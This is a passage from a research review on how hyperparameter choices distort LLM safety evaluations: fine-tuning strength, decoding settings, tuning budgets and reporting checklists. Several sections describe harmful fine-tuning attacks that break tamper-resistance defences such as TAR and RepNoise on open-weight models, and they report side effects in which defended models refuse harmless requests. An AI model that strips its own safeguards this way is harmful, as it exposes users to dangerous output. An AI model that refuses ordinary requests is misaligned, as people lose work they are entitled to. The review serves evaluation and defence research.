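Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much a fine-tuned model's harmfulness varies when the settings stay the same. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on Dolly and on Alpaca, two sets of ordinary instructions. They repeated each run with five random seeds and saved the model after each of five epochs. These runs, plus a set in which Llama trained on its own answers, produced 150 saved models.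 They tested each model on 440 unsafe requests and scored its harmfulness as the share it fulfilled.

Fine-tuning on the human-made data increased harmfulness substantially in every case, regardless of the seed, but the size of the increase varied between seeds. In the most extreme case, Llama trained on Dolly for four epochs scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. If two papers each ran a different defence once and got these two scores, readers would have no good reason to think that one defence was better.

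Fraser and colleagues remark that researchers usually run such experiments once, at one fixed setting, because of high costs. Their own study repeats the experiment with different seeds but keeps a single learning rate, 2 × 10⁻⁵, and they list the learning rate among the settings that still need testing. The result therefore shows how much safety varies between seeds at that learning rate, but not how it changes with the strength of the fine-tuning.

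In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of fine-tuning by changing the learning rate, batch size, number of epochs and gradient accumulation, which combines several batches into one update. They argue that poor optimisation choices cause much of the safety loss that earlier papers had treated as unavoidable. With the usual settings, Llama 2 7B answered 15.96% of harmful requests after training on Dolly and 18.46% after training on Alpaca. With the best settings, the rates were 4.62% and 8.08%.

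The improvement is too large to be explained by a lucky choice of settings. The percentages are consistent with a test of 520 requests, which gives each rate a standard error of less than 2 points, and two other models showed even larger falls. But the better settings had a drawback in all three models. The next table shows results after training on Dolly, with harmless requests scored out of 100.

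| Model | Harmful requests answered, usual settings | Harmful requests answered, best settings | Harmless requests, usual settings | Harmless requests, best settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 16.0% | 4.6% | 80.5 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 63.5% | 13.3% | 88.6 | 80.0 |
| Phi 3 3B | 49.0% | 18.3% | 82.9 | 77.6 |

The lower scores on harmless requests could mean that the gentler settings preserved some of the original model's excessive caution along with its safety. This suggests that some trade-off remains, though it doesn't undermine the claim that settings matter. Safety gains were also smaller on harder tests. Jailbreak prompts still succeeded against Llama 48.9% of the time, compared with 57.5% before.

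To avoid a compute-heavy search, Kim and colleagues propose keeping a running average of the weights, which pulls the model back towards earlier versions of itself. This reduced Llama's harmful rate to 2.70% on Dolly and left its score on harmless requests almost unchanged, at 80.0. However, this method also has a strength that must be chosen, which is how much the average favours earlier versions. The harmful rate was 10.19% at a setting of 0.01 and fell to zero at 0.4, but at 0.4 the quality of ordinary answers also dropped, from 4.46 to 3.29 out of 10.

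#### Conservative learning rates and broken output

A low learning rate may preserve safety, but users may choose a higher one to get better accuracy. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on seven tasks at rates of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁴. The higher rate generally improved task accuracy but greatly increased the loss of safety in all three models on most tasks. Earlier work had concluded that ordinary users were unlikely to produce a harmful model by accident. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this work underestimated the risk because it used conservative learning rates and models that were already safer. Testing a narrow range of rates can therefore miss a failure, although two rates a factor of ten apart can't show where between them the damage starts.

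In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue that many fine-tuning settings in the literature look arbitrary, and recommend that researchers choose settings by performance on the new task, as a practitioner would. They fine-tuned four models on five datasets with four configurations each and tested the models after every epoch. Harmfulness generally rose during the first two epochs and then fell, while accuracy on the new task kept improving. By the last epoch, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before fine-tuning. Stopping after one epoch would have made fine-tuning look more dangerous than stopping where accuracy was best. Fraser and colleagues had found that harmfulness stayed level or kept rising over five epochs, so the pattern doesn't hold for every model and dataset.

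Two of the datasets required one-letter or yes-or-no answers, and some models trained on them began to answer everything that way, including requests for harmful advice. The automatic safety judge, Llama Guard, labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. Depending on the judge, broken output can make a model look more dangerous, as it did here, or safer, as it did in the V-Steer experiment.

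### A learning-rate threshold for severe forgetting

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, reported a learning-rate threshold above which fine-tuning causes severe forgetting. Their study mainly concerns capability. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B on chemistry questions, software tool use and law exam questions, then measured how well it kept seven older capabilities, such as coding and mathematics, and two safety behaviors, refusing harmful requests and resisting jailbreaks. They call an average loss of more than 12 points catastrophic.

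This threshold was hard to detect from performance on the new task. Learning rates that scored within 3 points of the best result on that task caused anywhere from a little forgetting to a great deal. For tool use, one configuration with a lower learning rate and a smaller batch scored 1.03 points lower on the new task than a more aggressive one, but 9.27 points higher on the older abilities.

The rule for choosing a setting therefore matters as much here as it does in steering. On the chemistry task, choosing the setting with the highest combined performance on new and old tasks gave a gain of 34.6 points on the new task and a loss of 1.4 on the old ones. Choosing by the new task alone increased the gain by 2.2 points and the loss by 7.1.

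Better settings did not remove the trade-off on every task. On the law exam, the setting with the largest sum gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9. When Joshi and colleagues limited the loss to 2 points, the best gain from ordinary fine-tuning was 7.3 points, and it stayed the same when the limit was 3 points. An alternative method, in which the model learns from its own responses guided by the examples, gained 8.6 points within the 2-point limit and 18.5 within the 3-point limit.

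An average over nine abilities can also hide a loss of safety. If both safety scores fell by 9 points and the others stayed the same, the average would fall by only 2, which is within the strict limit. Most of the observed forgetting occurred on tests that required the model to write text, including the two safety tests, while multiple-choice scores were comparatively stable. Checking whether safety has a similar threshold would require plotting the safety scores separately.

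Sweeping one setting at a time is risky, as the results on batch size show. Kim and colleagues found that small batches combined with high learning rates hurt safety. Joshi and colleagues found that, below the threshold, smaller batches matched or improved the gain on the new task and didn't seem to increase forgetting. The two results are compatible if the extra steps from smaller batches do little harm when each step is small and a lot when each is large. A batch-size sweep at only one learning rate would show half of this pattern.

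Fine-tuning doesn't yet have a single measure of strength like the relative strength η for steering. One candidate is the distance between the original and the fine-tuned weights, which Kim and colleagues found to correlate with the harmful rate. But Joshi and colleagues tracked several versions of this distance and found no noticeable difference between runs with catastrophic forgetting and runs without it. The training loss didn't differ noticeably between them either. For now, researchers have to measure the side effects directly.

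Finding a good setting need not require a full sweep. Joshi and colleagues tested 21 settings for each task, then checked what a simple search would have found. The search starts with the smallest batch size and lowers the learning rate if the loss exceeds 2 points, or raises it otherwise. It needed only four settings per task, and found one as good as the full sweep's on two tasks and one 2.72 points worse on the third.

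### Defences that should survive further training

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further, for example to make it answer harmful requests. Some defences are meant to make this training fail, or make it ruin the model. Developers choose the defence's strength before release, and attackers then choose how and for how long to train. Researchers evaluating such a defence therefore have to test a range of attack strengths as well as a range of defence strengths.

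*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025; first released December 2024) re-examined two defences, RepNoise and TAR. RepNoise trains a model so that its activations on harmful material resemble random noise. TAR trains a model against simulated attacks. The paper that introduced TAR, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), described it as the first method to remain robust under the paper's tests.

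Qi and colleagues first repeated some of the original tests with the original code and five random seeds. The published results fell within the range of the repeats, so they had been reported correctly. But the original RepNoise tests used the training data in one fixed order. When Qi and colleagues shuffled it, the worst of the five runs produced a model almost as harmful as an undefended one at two of the three learning rates. With TAR, the defended model had originally scored about 25% on hazardous biology questions, the same as guessing. In each of the three TAR tests they repeated, at least one run raised accuracy above 60%, close to the level before the defence. Small changes to the training settings or software made the defences fail more consistently.

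An attacker can try repeatedly and needs only one run to succeed. If each run has an independent 30% chance of breaking a defence, the chance that at least one of five runs succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. A researcher who tests only once has a 70% chance of seeing the defence hold.

Averaging over different attacks can also hide the ones that succeed. The main result for TAR was an average over 28 attacks, most of them variations of the same kind of training. Suppose 25 attacks leave accuracy at 25% and three raise it to 65%. The average is 29%, which looks like a nearly perfect defence, although an attacker who finds any of the three has defeated it. Qi and colleagues also found side effects that the original evaluation had missed. An updated version of TAR responded to harmless biology questions as if they were dangerous and performed worse on a wider set of ordinary tasks.

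Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, asked what happens if an attacker changes only the length of training. They applied six defences to four models and trained each defended model on harmful examples for three epochs at each of three learning rates, giving 72 runs. They measured harmfulness (from 0 to 1) and capability at 21 points during each run, and trained undefended models the same way for comparison.

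All 72 defended models were more harmful after the attack than at release, by an average of 0.372. This is a weak criterion on its own, because a defence can make an attack harder without keeping harmfulness at its starting level, and the smallest increase was only 0.022. Comparing defended models with undefended ones is more informative. At the highest learning rate, the six defended versions of Llama 3.1 8B ended with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended version ended at 0.528, so the defences made practically no difference by that point.

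Other results depended on the defence and the model. The next table shows four runs at the highest learning rate.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness during training | Capability at release | Capability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama 2 7B | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP, Zephyr 7B | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA, Qwen3 8B | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
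| VAA, Zephyr 7B | Never above 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

Vaccine failed outright on Llama 2, since the model became both more harmful and more capable. With VAA on Qwen3, harmfulness later fell, but the capability score ended close to the level of guessing on four-option questions. The judge gives harmful answers a high score only if they are useful, so the fall doesn't mean that the model became safe again. The attacker still ended up with a poor model, which counts in the defence's favour.

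VAA on Zephyr is the one clear exception, having held at all three learning rates. But the defended model's capability was 0.425 before any attack, compared with 0.664 for the undefended model, so this protection comes with a large loss of capability. Zloczower and colleagues also point out that three epochs is a limited test, and a longer one might have broken this defence too. They used one seed per run, so the individual curves are uncertain, but noise between seeds is very unlikely to explain an increase in all 72.

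Their paper cites a rule from research on attacks against image classifiers and other models, which is to plot the attack's success against the number of steps and check that doubling the steps doesn't increase it. Plotting the defended and undefended models together also shows how much extra training a defence makes an attacker do, much as Pinto's midpoints show how much extra steering an agent needs. Zloczower and colleagues conclude that current defences mostly delay an attack. The delay looks short in most of their runs, because harmfulness rose within the first epoch, as it did in the undefended models.

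## Decoding adjustments and unequal tuning

Researchers can usually test another decoding setting just by generating more text. This makes it easy to try many more settings for a new method than for the older methods it is compared with, which can make the new method look better than it is.

### Temperature, truncation and guidance weights

Models that sample their text have a temperature T, which divides the token scores before the softmax:

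p(z) ∝ e^(y(z)/T)

At temperature T = 1, the model samples from its own probabilities. As T approaches 0, all the probability moves to the most likely token, a limit called greedy decoding. A higher T flattens the distribution. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sentence about rainbows whose next word should be "light". The probability of "light" falls from 98.3% at T = 1 to 34.4% at T = 3, where much of the rest goes to words that don't fit.

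Truncation removes unlikely tokens before the model samples. There are three common rules:

- Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens.
- Top-p keeps the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.
- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the most likely token's.

A larger k in top-k or p in top-p removes fewer tokens, while a larger min-p fraction removes more. The settings also aren't directly comparable. If the five most likely tokens have probabilities of 80, 7, 3, 2 and 1%, top-p at 0.9 keeps the first three. Min-p at 0.1 keeps only the first, because its threshold is a tenth of 80%, or 8%.

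The order of temperature and truncation also matters. If the software truncates first, top-p at 0.9 leaves only "light" in the rainbow sentence, and no temperature can restore the other words. If it applies a temperature of 3 first, top-p keeps many words. A paper therefore has to report the order as well as both settings.

Safety decoding methods add a guidance weight, such as the α of contrastive decoding, to these settings.

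### Three safety decoding methods

*SafeDecoding* fine-tunes a copy of the model, called the expert, on the model's own refusals of 36 harmful requests. For each of the first m tokens of a reply, it considers only tokens that rank near the top for both models, widening the list until it has at least c of them. It then combines the original probability p and the expert's probability p′:

P(z) = p(z) + α(p′(z) − p(z))

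Setting α = 0 gives the original model, and α = 1 gives the expert. The paper uses α = 3, which moves three times as far from the original model as the expert does. It also uses m = 2, c = 5 and greedy decoding.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that the expert is more cautious than the original model on a harmful request and slightly more cautious on a harmless one. The table gives the combined values for two possible opening words. Some values are negative, but this doesn't affect greedy decoding, which picks the word with the largest value.

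| α | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request: "Sure" | 0.90 | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.60 |
| Harmful request: "Sorry" | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Harmless request: "Here" | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Harmless request: "Sorry" | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The harmful request is refused at every α above about 1.1, so a sweep that measured only attacks would show no further change. But at α = 3 the harmless request is refused too, although each model alone would have answered it.

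*SafeDecoding* reports a sweep of this kind, varying α, m and c on one model, Vicuna 7B. It measures the success rate of attacks and the harmfulness of the replies, both of which fall and then level off. The paper concludes that the method is insensitive to its settings when α is at least 3, m at least 2 and c at least 7. The operating point is at the lower edge of this stable region for α and m, and below it for c. The discussion of the sweep gives no reason for the ranges. Because the sweep doesn't measure helpfulness, it can't show where the failure regime begins.

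The paper measures helpfulness at the operating point, and the loss was small. On MT-Bench, a test of general instruction-following scored out of 10, Vicuna fell from 6.70 to 6.63 and Llama 2 from 6.38 to 6.07, so needless refusals can't have been common on those instructions. Harmless requests with alarming wording would be a harder test.

The two safety measures err in opposite directions. The success rate counts a reply as safe if it contains a stock refusal phrase, so gibberish without such a phrase counts as a successful attack. The harmfulness score comes from GPT-4, which would probably rate gibberish as harmless. The phrase check also counts replies as safe when they begin with a refusal and then comply, which the paper found in 31 of 250 responses.

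Hu and colleagues' sweep of contrastive decoding was more informative because it measured quality at every strength and found that quality collapsed at the highest. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* used only one value for the third method, the token bonus.

### Refusals at different temperatures

*SafeDecoding* also found that attacks succeeded slightly more often with top-p sampling than with greedy decoding, and that their success rate increased with p, because sampling can pick a harmful token that the method has only made less likely. A safety score therefore depends on ordinary decoding settings as well as on the guidance weight.

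*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured this dependence without any added defence. It gave 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, at four temperatures with five random seeds each. A judge model labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table shows the percentage of requests whose label changed between seeds at the same temperature.

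| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 12.0 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 17.6 | 15.4 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 18.6 | 20.1 |
| 1.0 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 18.4 | 22.8 |

Labels changed even under greedy decoding, which involves no random sampling. Larsen attributes this to small numerical differences in the computation and to inconsistency in the judge.

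The average rate of full compliance followed a different pattern and was lowest, at 3.0%, at T = 1.0. This may not mean that a higher temperature makes models safer, since Larsen suggests that the text may simply have become less coherent. He did not score coherence, so his results can't show whether this happened. Broken output makes compliance rates hard to interpret in steering experiments too.

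The share of requests with a changed label also depends on the number of runs per request. A request with a 5% chance of getting a different label on each run will show a change 23% of the time in five runs and 64% of the time in twenty. This share is therefore comparable only between studies with the same number of runs. For Llama, a single response matched the most common label 98.7% of the time under greedy decoding and 90.3% at temperature 1.0. Larsen recommends one run per request for greedy decoding, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones.

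### The dispute over min-p

The best-documented dispute about unequal tuning of decoding methods concerns min-p, which is designed to keep text coherent and varied at high temperatures. Min-p is not a safety method, but a safety paper could have any of the problems raised in the dispute.

Nguyen and colleagues claimed that min-p improves the quality and diversity of text, especially at high temperatures. The International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference, selected the paper for an oral presentation in 2025. The next table gives Mistral 7B's percentage accuracy on GSM8K, the set of math word problems.

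| Temperature | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 29.6 | 17.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Top-p | 36.1 | 27.7 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Min-p | 35.2 | 30.9 | 18.4 | 6.2 | 0.0 |

At a fixed temperature of 1.5, min-p scores much higher than top-p. But someone who only wanted correct answers would choose a temperature of 0.7, where top-p scores 0.9 points higher, a difference within the margin of error.

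The researchers took their settings partly from outside sources, including published quality scores and recommendations from model providers and the inventors of the older methods. They used 0.9 and 0.95 for top-p. They used 0.05 and 0.1 for min-p, which were common among open-source users and had done well in the researchers' own tests on GSM8K and the other evaluations. They also tried 0.2 and 0.3 for min-p. Their main tables show the settings with the best overall results for each method, which introduces some selection bias.

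Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) re-examined this evidence in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*. For GSM8K, they compared four samplers (top-k, top-p, min-p and sampling without truncation) on nine models, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. They used 31 temperatures from 0 to 3, six thresholds for each truncation rule (186 combinations per rule) and three seeds. For each sampler, they then drew N combinations at random, recorded the best score, and averaged it over 150 repeats. For N from 1 to 100, min-p roughly matched the other samplers or did worse.

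Nguyen and colleagues objected that the prompt format suited only Llama models. Schaeffer and colleagues reran the experiment with the standard format and got nearly the same result, except that min-p now came out ahead on 2 of 12 models.

#### Stories rated by a judge model and by people

In a creative-writing test, a judge model compared stories from each sampler with stories from plain sampling at T = 1. Schaeffer and colleagues found that min-p had been tried with about twice as many settings as top-p and about ten times as many as plain sampling. The original min-p paper also reported the higher of two scores for min-p (52.01%) but the lower of two for top-p (50.07% rather than 50.43%). A revised version gives the higher top-p score.

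Each score has a 95% confidence interval of about ±3.7 points, or a standard error of 1.9, so trying more settings tends to raise the best score by chance. If all settings were equally good and their errors independent, the best of ten would score about 3 points too high on average, while a single setting would have no such bias. Going from five settings to ten would add less than 1 point. The extra tuning therefore matters much more in the comparison with plain sampling than in the one with top-p.

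The revised paper's full results contain an example of such luck. The highest score, 56.5%, came from min-p at 0.1 and T = 1.5, but the same setting scored 52.9% with another random seed.

In the first human study, a poor setting weakened the top-p baseline. One of the two top-p values was 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding, and readers rated the diversity of its stories at about 2 out of 10. Nguyen and colleagues pooled these ratings with the others in a single significance test. Schaeffer and colleagues left out the 0.1 condition and made 12 comparisons between min-p and the two other samplers. Only one was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. They also found that the original paper had omitted the ratings for plain sampling, a third of the data.

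Nguyen and colleagues responded by adding the missing ratings and running a second human study, with top-p at 0.9 and 0.95. They say the new study reinforced their findings. Schaeffer and colleagues read the same data as further evidence against min-p, because min-p led only under conditions where ratings were lower than those it achieved under other conditions.

The revised paper also defends comparisons at fixed temperatures, arguing that users often choose a temperature first. It adds a comparison of min-p and top-p that plots accuracy on GSM8K against the diversity of the correct answers. Min-p had the better trade-off. The comparison used the same number of settings for each method, 20, but only one model.

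The two sides are partly answering different questions. The re-analysis compared the highest accuracy each sampler can reach and found no clear advantage for min-p. Much of the original evidence concerns which sampler still works at a high temperature, and min-p does better there. In the terms used for steering, min-p seems to have a wider usable range of temperatures but no higher peak. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that min-p may sometimes help at high temperatures, but point out that performance there is much worse overall.

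*p-less Sampling* (Tan, Wu and Howard, 2025) sets the truncation threshold to the sum of the squared token probabilities, so users don't have to tune it. If ten tokens each have a probability of 10%, the threshold is 0.1 and all ten stay. If one token has a probability of 80%, the threshold is at least 0.64 and only that token stays. Users still have to choose a temperature.

### The expected best score

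Schaeffer and colleagues estimated the best of N settings by repeated random draws. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, had given a formula for a quantity of this kind, which needs no experiments beyond the original search. Let F(v) be the share of tested settings that score v or less, and F(v−) the share that score less than v. If a researcher draws n settings at random, the chance that all of them score v or less is F(v)^n. The chance that the best score is exactly v is therefore F(v)^n − F(v−)^n, and the expected best score is

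E(n) = Σ v · (F(v)^n − F(v−)^n)

where the sum runs over the different scores. Suppose four settings of one method score 0.60, 0.62, 0.64 and 0.70.

| Score v | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F(v) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Chance of being the best of four draws | 0.004 | 0.059 | 0.254 | 0.684 |

The expected best is 0.64 from one draw, 0.66 from two and about 0.68 from four. If a paper compared one draw from this method, as a baseline, with the best of four draws from the same method under a new name, it would on average report an improvement of about 4 points.

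The formula assumes random draws, which can repeat. In the example, four draws have a 32% chance of all missing the setting that scores 0.70. A researcher who tests all four settings will find it, so the formula understates the best score from a complete grid. It also doesn't describe tuning by hand, where each result guides the next choice. It doesn't correct for selection bias either, so the chosen setting still needs a test on fresh data.

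The score used to tune a safety method also has to include side effects. Otherwise, a larger tuning budget may increase the chance of picking a strength that damages the model.

Dodge and colleagues found that which model wins a comparison can depend on how many settings are tried for each. They tested 50 random settings each for a simple classifier (logistic regression) and a small neural network on judging the sentiment of sentences. Logistic regression had the higher expected score with up to about ten settings, and the neural network did with more. Papers usually don't report enough for readers to check for this. Of 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 language-processing conference, 74% gave at least some of their best settings, but only 10% gave the number of settings tried and 8% the limits of the search.

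When two methods are tuned unequally and the more heavily tuned one wins, the cause may be the method, the extra tuning or both. Min-p's lead over plain sampling in the creative-writing test is an example. If the less tuned method wins, tuning it more wouldn't reverse the result. This applies to prompting's lead over steering in AxBench, since prompting had no strength to tune.

Equal tuning budgets don't guarantee a fair comparison either. Unlearning benchmarks that use one shared configuration try the same number of settings for every method, but that configuration may suit only some of them.

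### Broad and narrow ranges at 20 trials

The range of settings searched matters as well as the number of trials. Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, tested a broad range and a narrower one inside it for AdamW, a widely used rule for updating a network's weights during training. They ran 100 settings from each range on eight training tasks, then simulated a budget of 20 trials by repeatedly drawing 20 of the 100 results and keeping the best.

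| | Narrow range | Broad range |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.0002 to 0.005 | 0.000005 to 0.02 |
| Weight decay (a pull towards small weights) | 0.02 to 0.5 | 0.000005 to 2 |
| Typical best error, ResNet-50 image classifier | 23.3% | 24.3% |
| Typical best error, vision transformer | 22.0% | 23.6% |

The narrow range did better on all eight tasks, although on two of them the difference was less than 0.1% of the score. This is because the broad search rarely sampled from the narrow range. Its draws were uniform on a logarithmic scale, so about 39% of its learning rates and 25% of its weight decays fell inside the narrow range. Both did in only about one combination in ten, or two in a budget of 20. The broad search also varied a third hyperparameter, which the narrow one kept fixed.

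With an unlimited budget, the broad range could never do worse than the narrow one, but a researcher with 20 trials could weaken a baseline by giving it a range that looks generous. The opposite problem is that a good narrow range often comes from earlier experiments. Dahl and colleagues call this kind of tuning "off the books", and a count of trials doesn't include it.

Researchers still need wide steering sweeps to find where a method fails, but comparing the best scores of two methods on a small search budget requires ranges that suit the budget. These needs conflict less when strength is the only setting, because 20 values can cover a wide range of one number quite densely. The conflict becomes serious when a search covers the layer, the strength and several other choices at once.

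### Settings and random seeds

Researchers with limited computing power also have to decide whether to try more settings or repeat the same ones with new seeds. The largest body of evidence on this comes from outside safety. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained ten algorithms on fixed sets of recorded behaviour to control simulated robots and play video games. They tried up to 200 settings for each combination of algorithm and dataset.

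Scores varied more between settings than between seeds in 92% of the combinations, or 83% with outliers removed. But among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were about equal. It therefore makes sense to use most of a small budget to try different settings at first, and to repeat seeds once the search has found a good region.

Finding a good setting sometimes took fewer trials than getting a stable ranking of the algorithms. On the robot-control tasks, most of the improvement came within 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking took longer to stabilize. On the video games, the ranking stabilized within about 10 to 25 trials, while the best scores were still rising. Safety methods may need a different number of trials, since many have fewer settings and all have side effects to measure.

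Omi and colleagues also checked whether their ranges were too narrow. They calculated the share of the best 10% of trials that had at least one setting within 5% of the edge of its range, and compared it with the share among all trials. They needed this comparison because a trial with many settings will often have one near an edge by chance. For one algorithm, 85% of all trials did. The two shares typically differed by only 0.1 percentage points, so good settings weren't concentrated near the edges. In the unlearning search by Chew and colleagues, by contrast, most of the chosen learning rates were at an edge.

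### Choosing features as well as strengths

Researchers can also put their tuning effort into the wrong setting. AxBench concluded that even simple baselines steer better than sparse autoencoders. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) argues that sparse autoencoders steer much better than this result suggests when researchers select and label the features differently.

AxBench took its concepts from feature descriptions written by a language model. Jørgensen and Hansen used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites whose users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". They checked how well the activity of each feature in Gemma 2 9B predicted each tag, then kept the 50 best matches that also passed a test of the feature's influence on the output. They developed the procedure on one layer and seven of the sites, and also tested it on a second layer and four other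 sites.

They steered with each feature at 20 strengths and chose the strength by cross-validation, selecting it on some instructions and testing it on others. On several sites, the features scored close to AxBench's result for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, but still below prompting.

Wu and colleagues chose a strength for each concept in AxBench, with only five instructions to guide the choice, although Jørgensen and Hansen say that AxBench used one strength for all features. Jørgensen and Hansen also chose a strength for each feature, so better tuning of the strength is unlikely to explain most of the improvement. When they tested 100 randomly chosen features with the existing descriptions, the features scored about as badly as AxBench had reported.

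The choice of concepts also favours sparse autoencoders in their comparison. AxBench requires each method to steer towards a given concept, while the new procedure keeps only concepts for which it has found a good feature. The LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts, which may be harder, since prompting also scored higher on the new ones. Easier concepts can't explain the whole result, because the gap between steering and prompting in concept expression mostly closed, and the selected features beat random ones even when both kept their old descriptions. A fairer test would give every method the same concepts and count the search for a feature as part of the tuning budget.

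## What a paper should report

Readers could spot most of the problems described so far if papers reported a few more numbers about their sweeps. Conferences already ask authors for some of these numbers, though rarely in a form that suits safety methods.

### What existing checklists ask for

Everyone who submits to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, must complete a checklist. NeurIPS (2026) asks whether the paper gives the details needed to understand the results, including hyperparameters (settings that researchers choose, such as a steering strength) and "how they were chosen". An author who wrote only "we chose α = 4 by grid search" could answer yes. NeurIPS does not ask which values the author tried. It does ask whether the project used more computing power than the reported experiments, for example on failed runs, but not what those runs found.

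ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to the main conferences on language processing, tells authors in its guidance to report the results of hyperparameter searches, even if they stopped early or didn't produce the best result, and to name the data they used for tuning. An author who followed this guidance fully would reveal the range they searched, but the checklist question it accompanies mentions only the search and the best values.

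Older checklists were more explicit. The *Machine Learning Paper Reproducibility Checklist* asked for the range of hyperparameters considered, how they were selected and the exact number of runs. The *Reproducibility Checklist* for ACL 2021 asked for the bounds of each hyperparameter.

The most detailed form comes from reinforcement learning. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, ask authors to fill in the limits of every setting, the tuning budget, and the random seeds used for tuning and for testing, and to explain any difference in budget between methods. Separate test seeds matter because tuned settings can perform much worse on new seeds. On one task where lower scores are better, an automatic search found settings that averaged 71 on the tuning seeds and 341 on new ones.

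Eimer and colleagues also want methods that share a setting, such as the learning rate, to use the same range for it. This works less well for safety methods, because a narrow shared range can favour one of them. In the unlearning comparison by Chew and colleagues, one method had almost no effect at a learning rate that suited another. Readers would learn more if papers gave a reason for each range.

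Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, offer a checklist specifically for steering. They studied a small Llama model that had to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The unsteered model never answered "contradiction". A steering vector seemed to fix this completely when they applied it only to the contradictions. When they applied it to 500 items of the kind the model already handled well, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model now answered "contradiction" to most of them.

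Their five-item checklist would catch this kind of failure. It includes testing the vector on tasks the model can already do, comparing steering every input with steering only selected ones, and checking whether the vector merely promotes one answer. No item covers the grid of strengths, although the paper's own sweep shows why one should. According to the text, strengths up to 0.5 are too weak to fix the contradictions, and strengths from 1.0 upwards damage everything else. But in the results table, accuracy on the mixed test set is 100% at 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and 68.3% at the selected strength of 1.5. If the table is right, Yuan and Vlachos simply chose too high a strength. Reporting accuracy separately for the two kinds of test item at every strength would show whether the text or the table is correct.

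### Whether checklists change what authors report

The best evidence that checklists help comes from *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023), which analysed the checklists of 10,405 submissions to four conferences in 2020 and 2021. It compared these with the 50 papers from 2018 that Dodge and colleagues had checked by hand, none of which reported everything on the proposed list. Eight of ten items appeared more often after the conferences introduced the checklist.

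The two sets of figures aren't fully comparable, because the later ones are the authors' own answers. Magnusson and colleagues cite a check at NeurIPS 2019, where 38.8% of submissions claimed to provide code but reviewers confirmed it for only 27.7%. Overclaiming on that scale could account for a small increase but not a large one. Reporting also levelled off quickly, barely changing between the four conferences.

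They also found that researchers answered "not applicable" to every hyperparameter question for 22% of submissions, and some explained that they hadn't trained a model. Someone who steers an existing model could give the same answer, even though the steering strength may determine the whole result.

Reviewers don't always find the answers useful. In *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), 34% of NeurIPS reviewers said the checklist helped them evaluate a submission. At two of the language conferences, 77% of reviewers called it somewhat or very useful, but they chose from different response options.

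Since EMNLP 2025, a large language-processing conference, the organisers have published completed checklists with the accepted papers. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, examined the first set. Authors who answer "no" are supposed to explain why, but 44.9% of these explanations in the main track were empty or no longer than ten words. Ten words can be enough, so this figure somewhat overstates the problem. In 15.5% of main-track checklists, authors answered "no" to a general question and "yes" to a question that depended on it, though the rate was 2.8% for the questions on experiments. The study covers one year, so it can't show whether publication made authors more careful.

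Asking for numbers instead of a yes or no should make empty answers harder to give, because an author can't report the lowest strength that failed without having looked for it. Nobody seems to have tested whether this works for safety papers.

### Raising the strength until something fails

Researchers who attack image classifiers check their attacks by raising the attack budget until the defence fails, even if no real attacker would go that far. The budget, ε, is the most the attacker may change each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, to make the classifier give a wrong answer. At ε = 0.5, the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than chance. If a defended classifier still scores 60% at that budget, the attack must be faulty, and the classifier's score at small ε is no evidence of robustness either.

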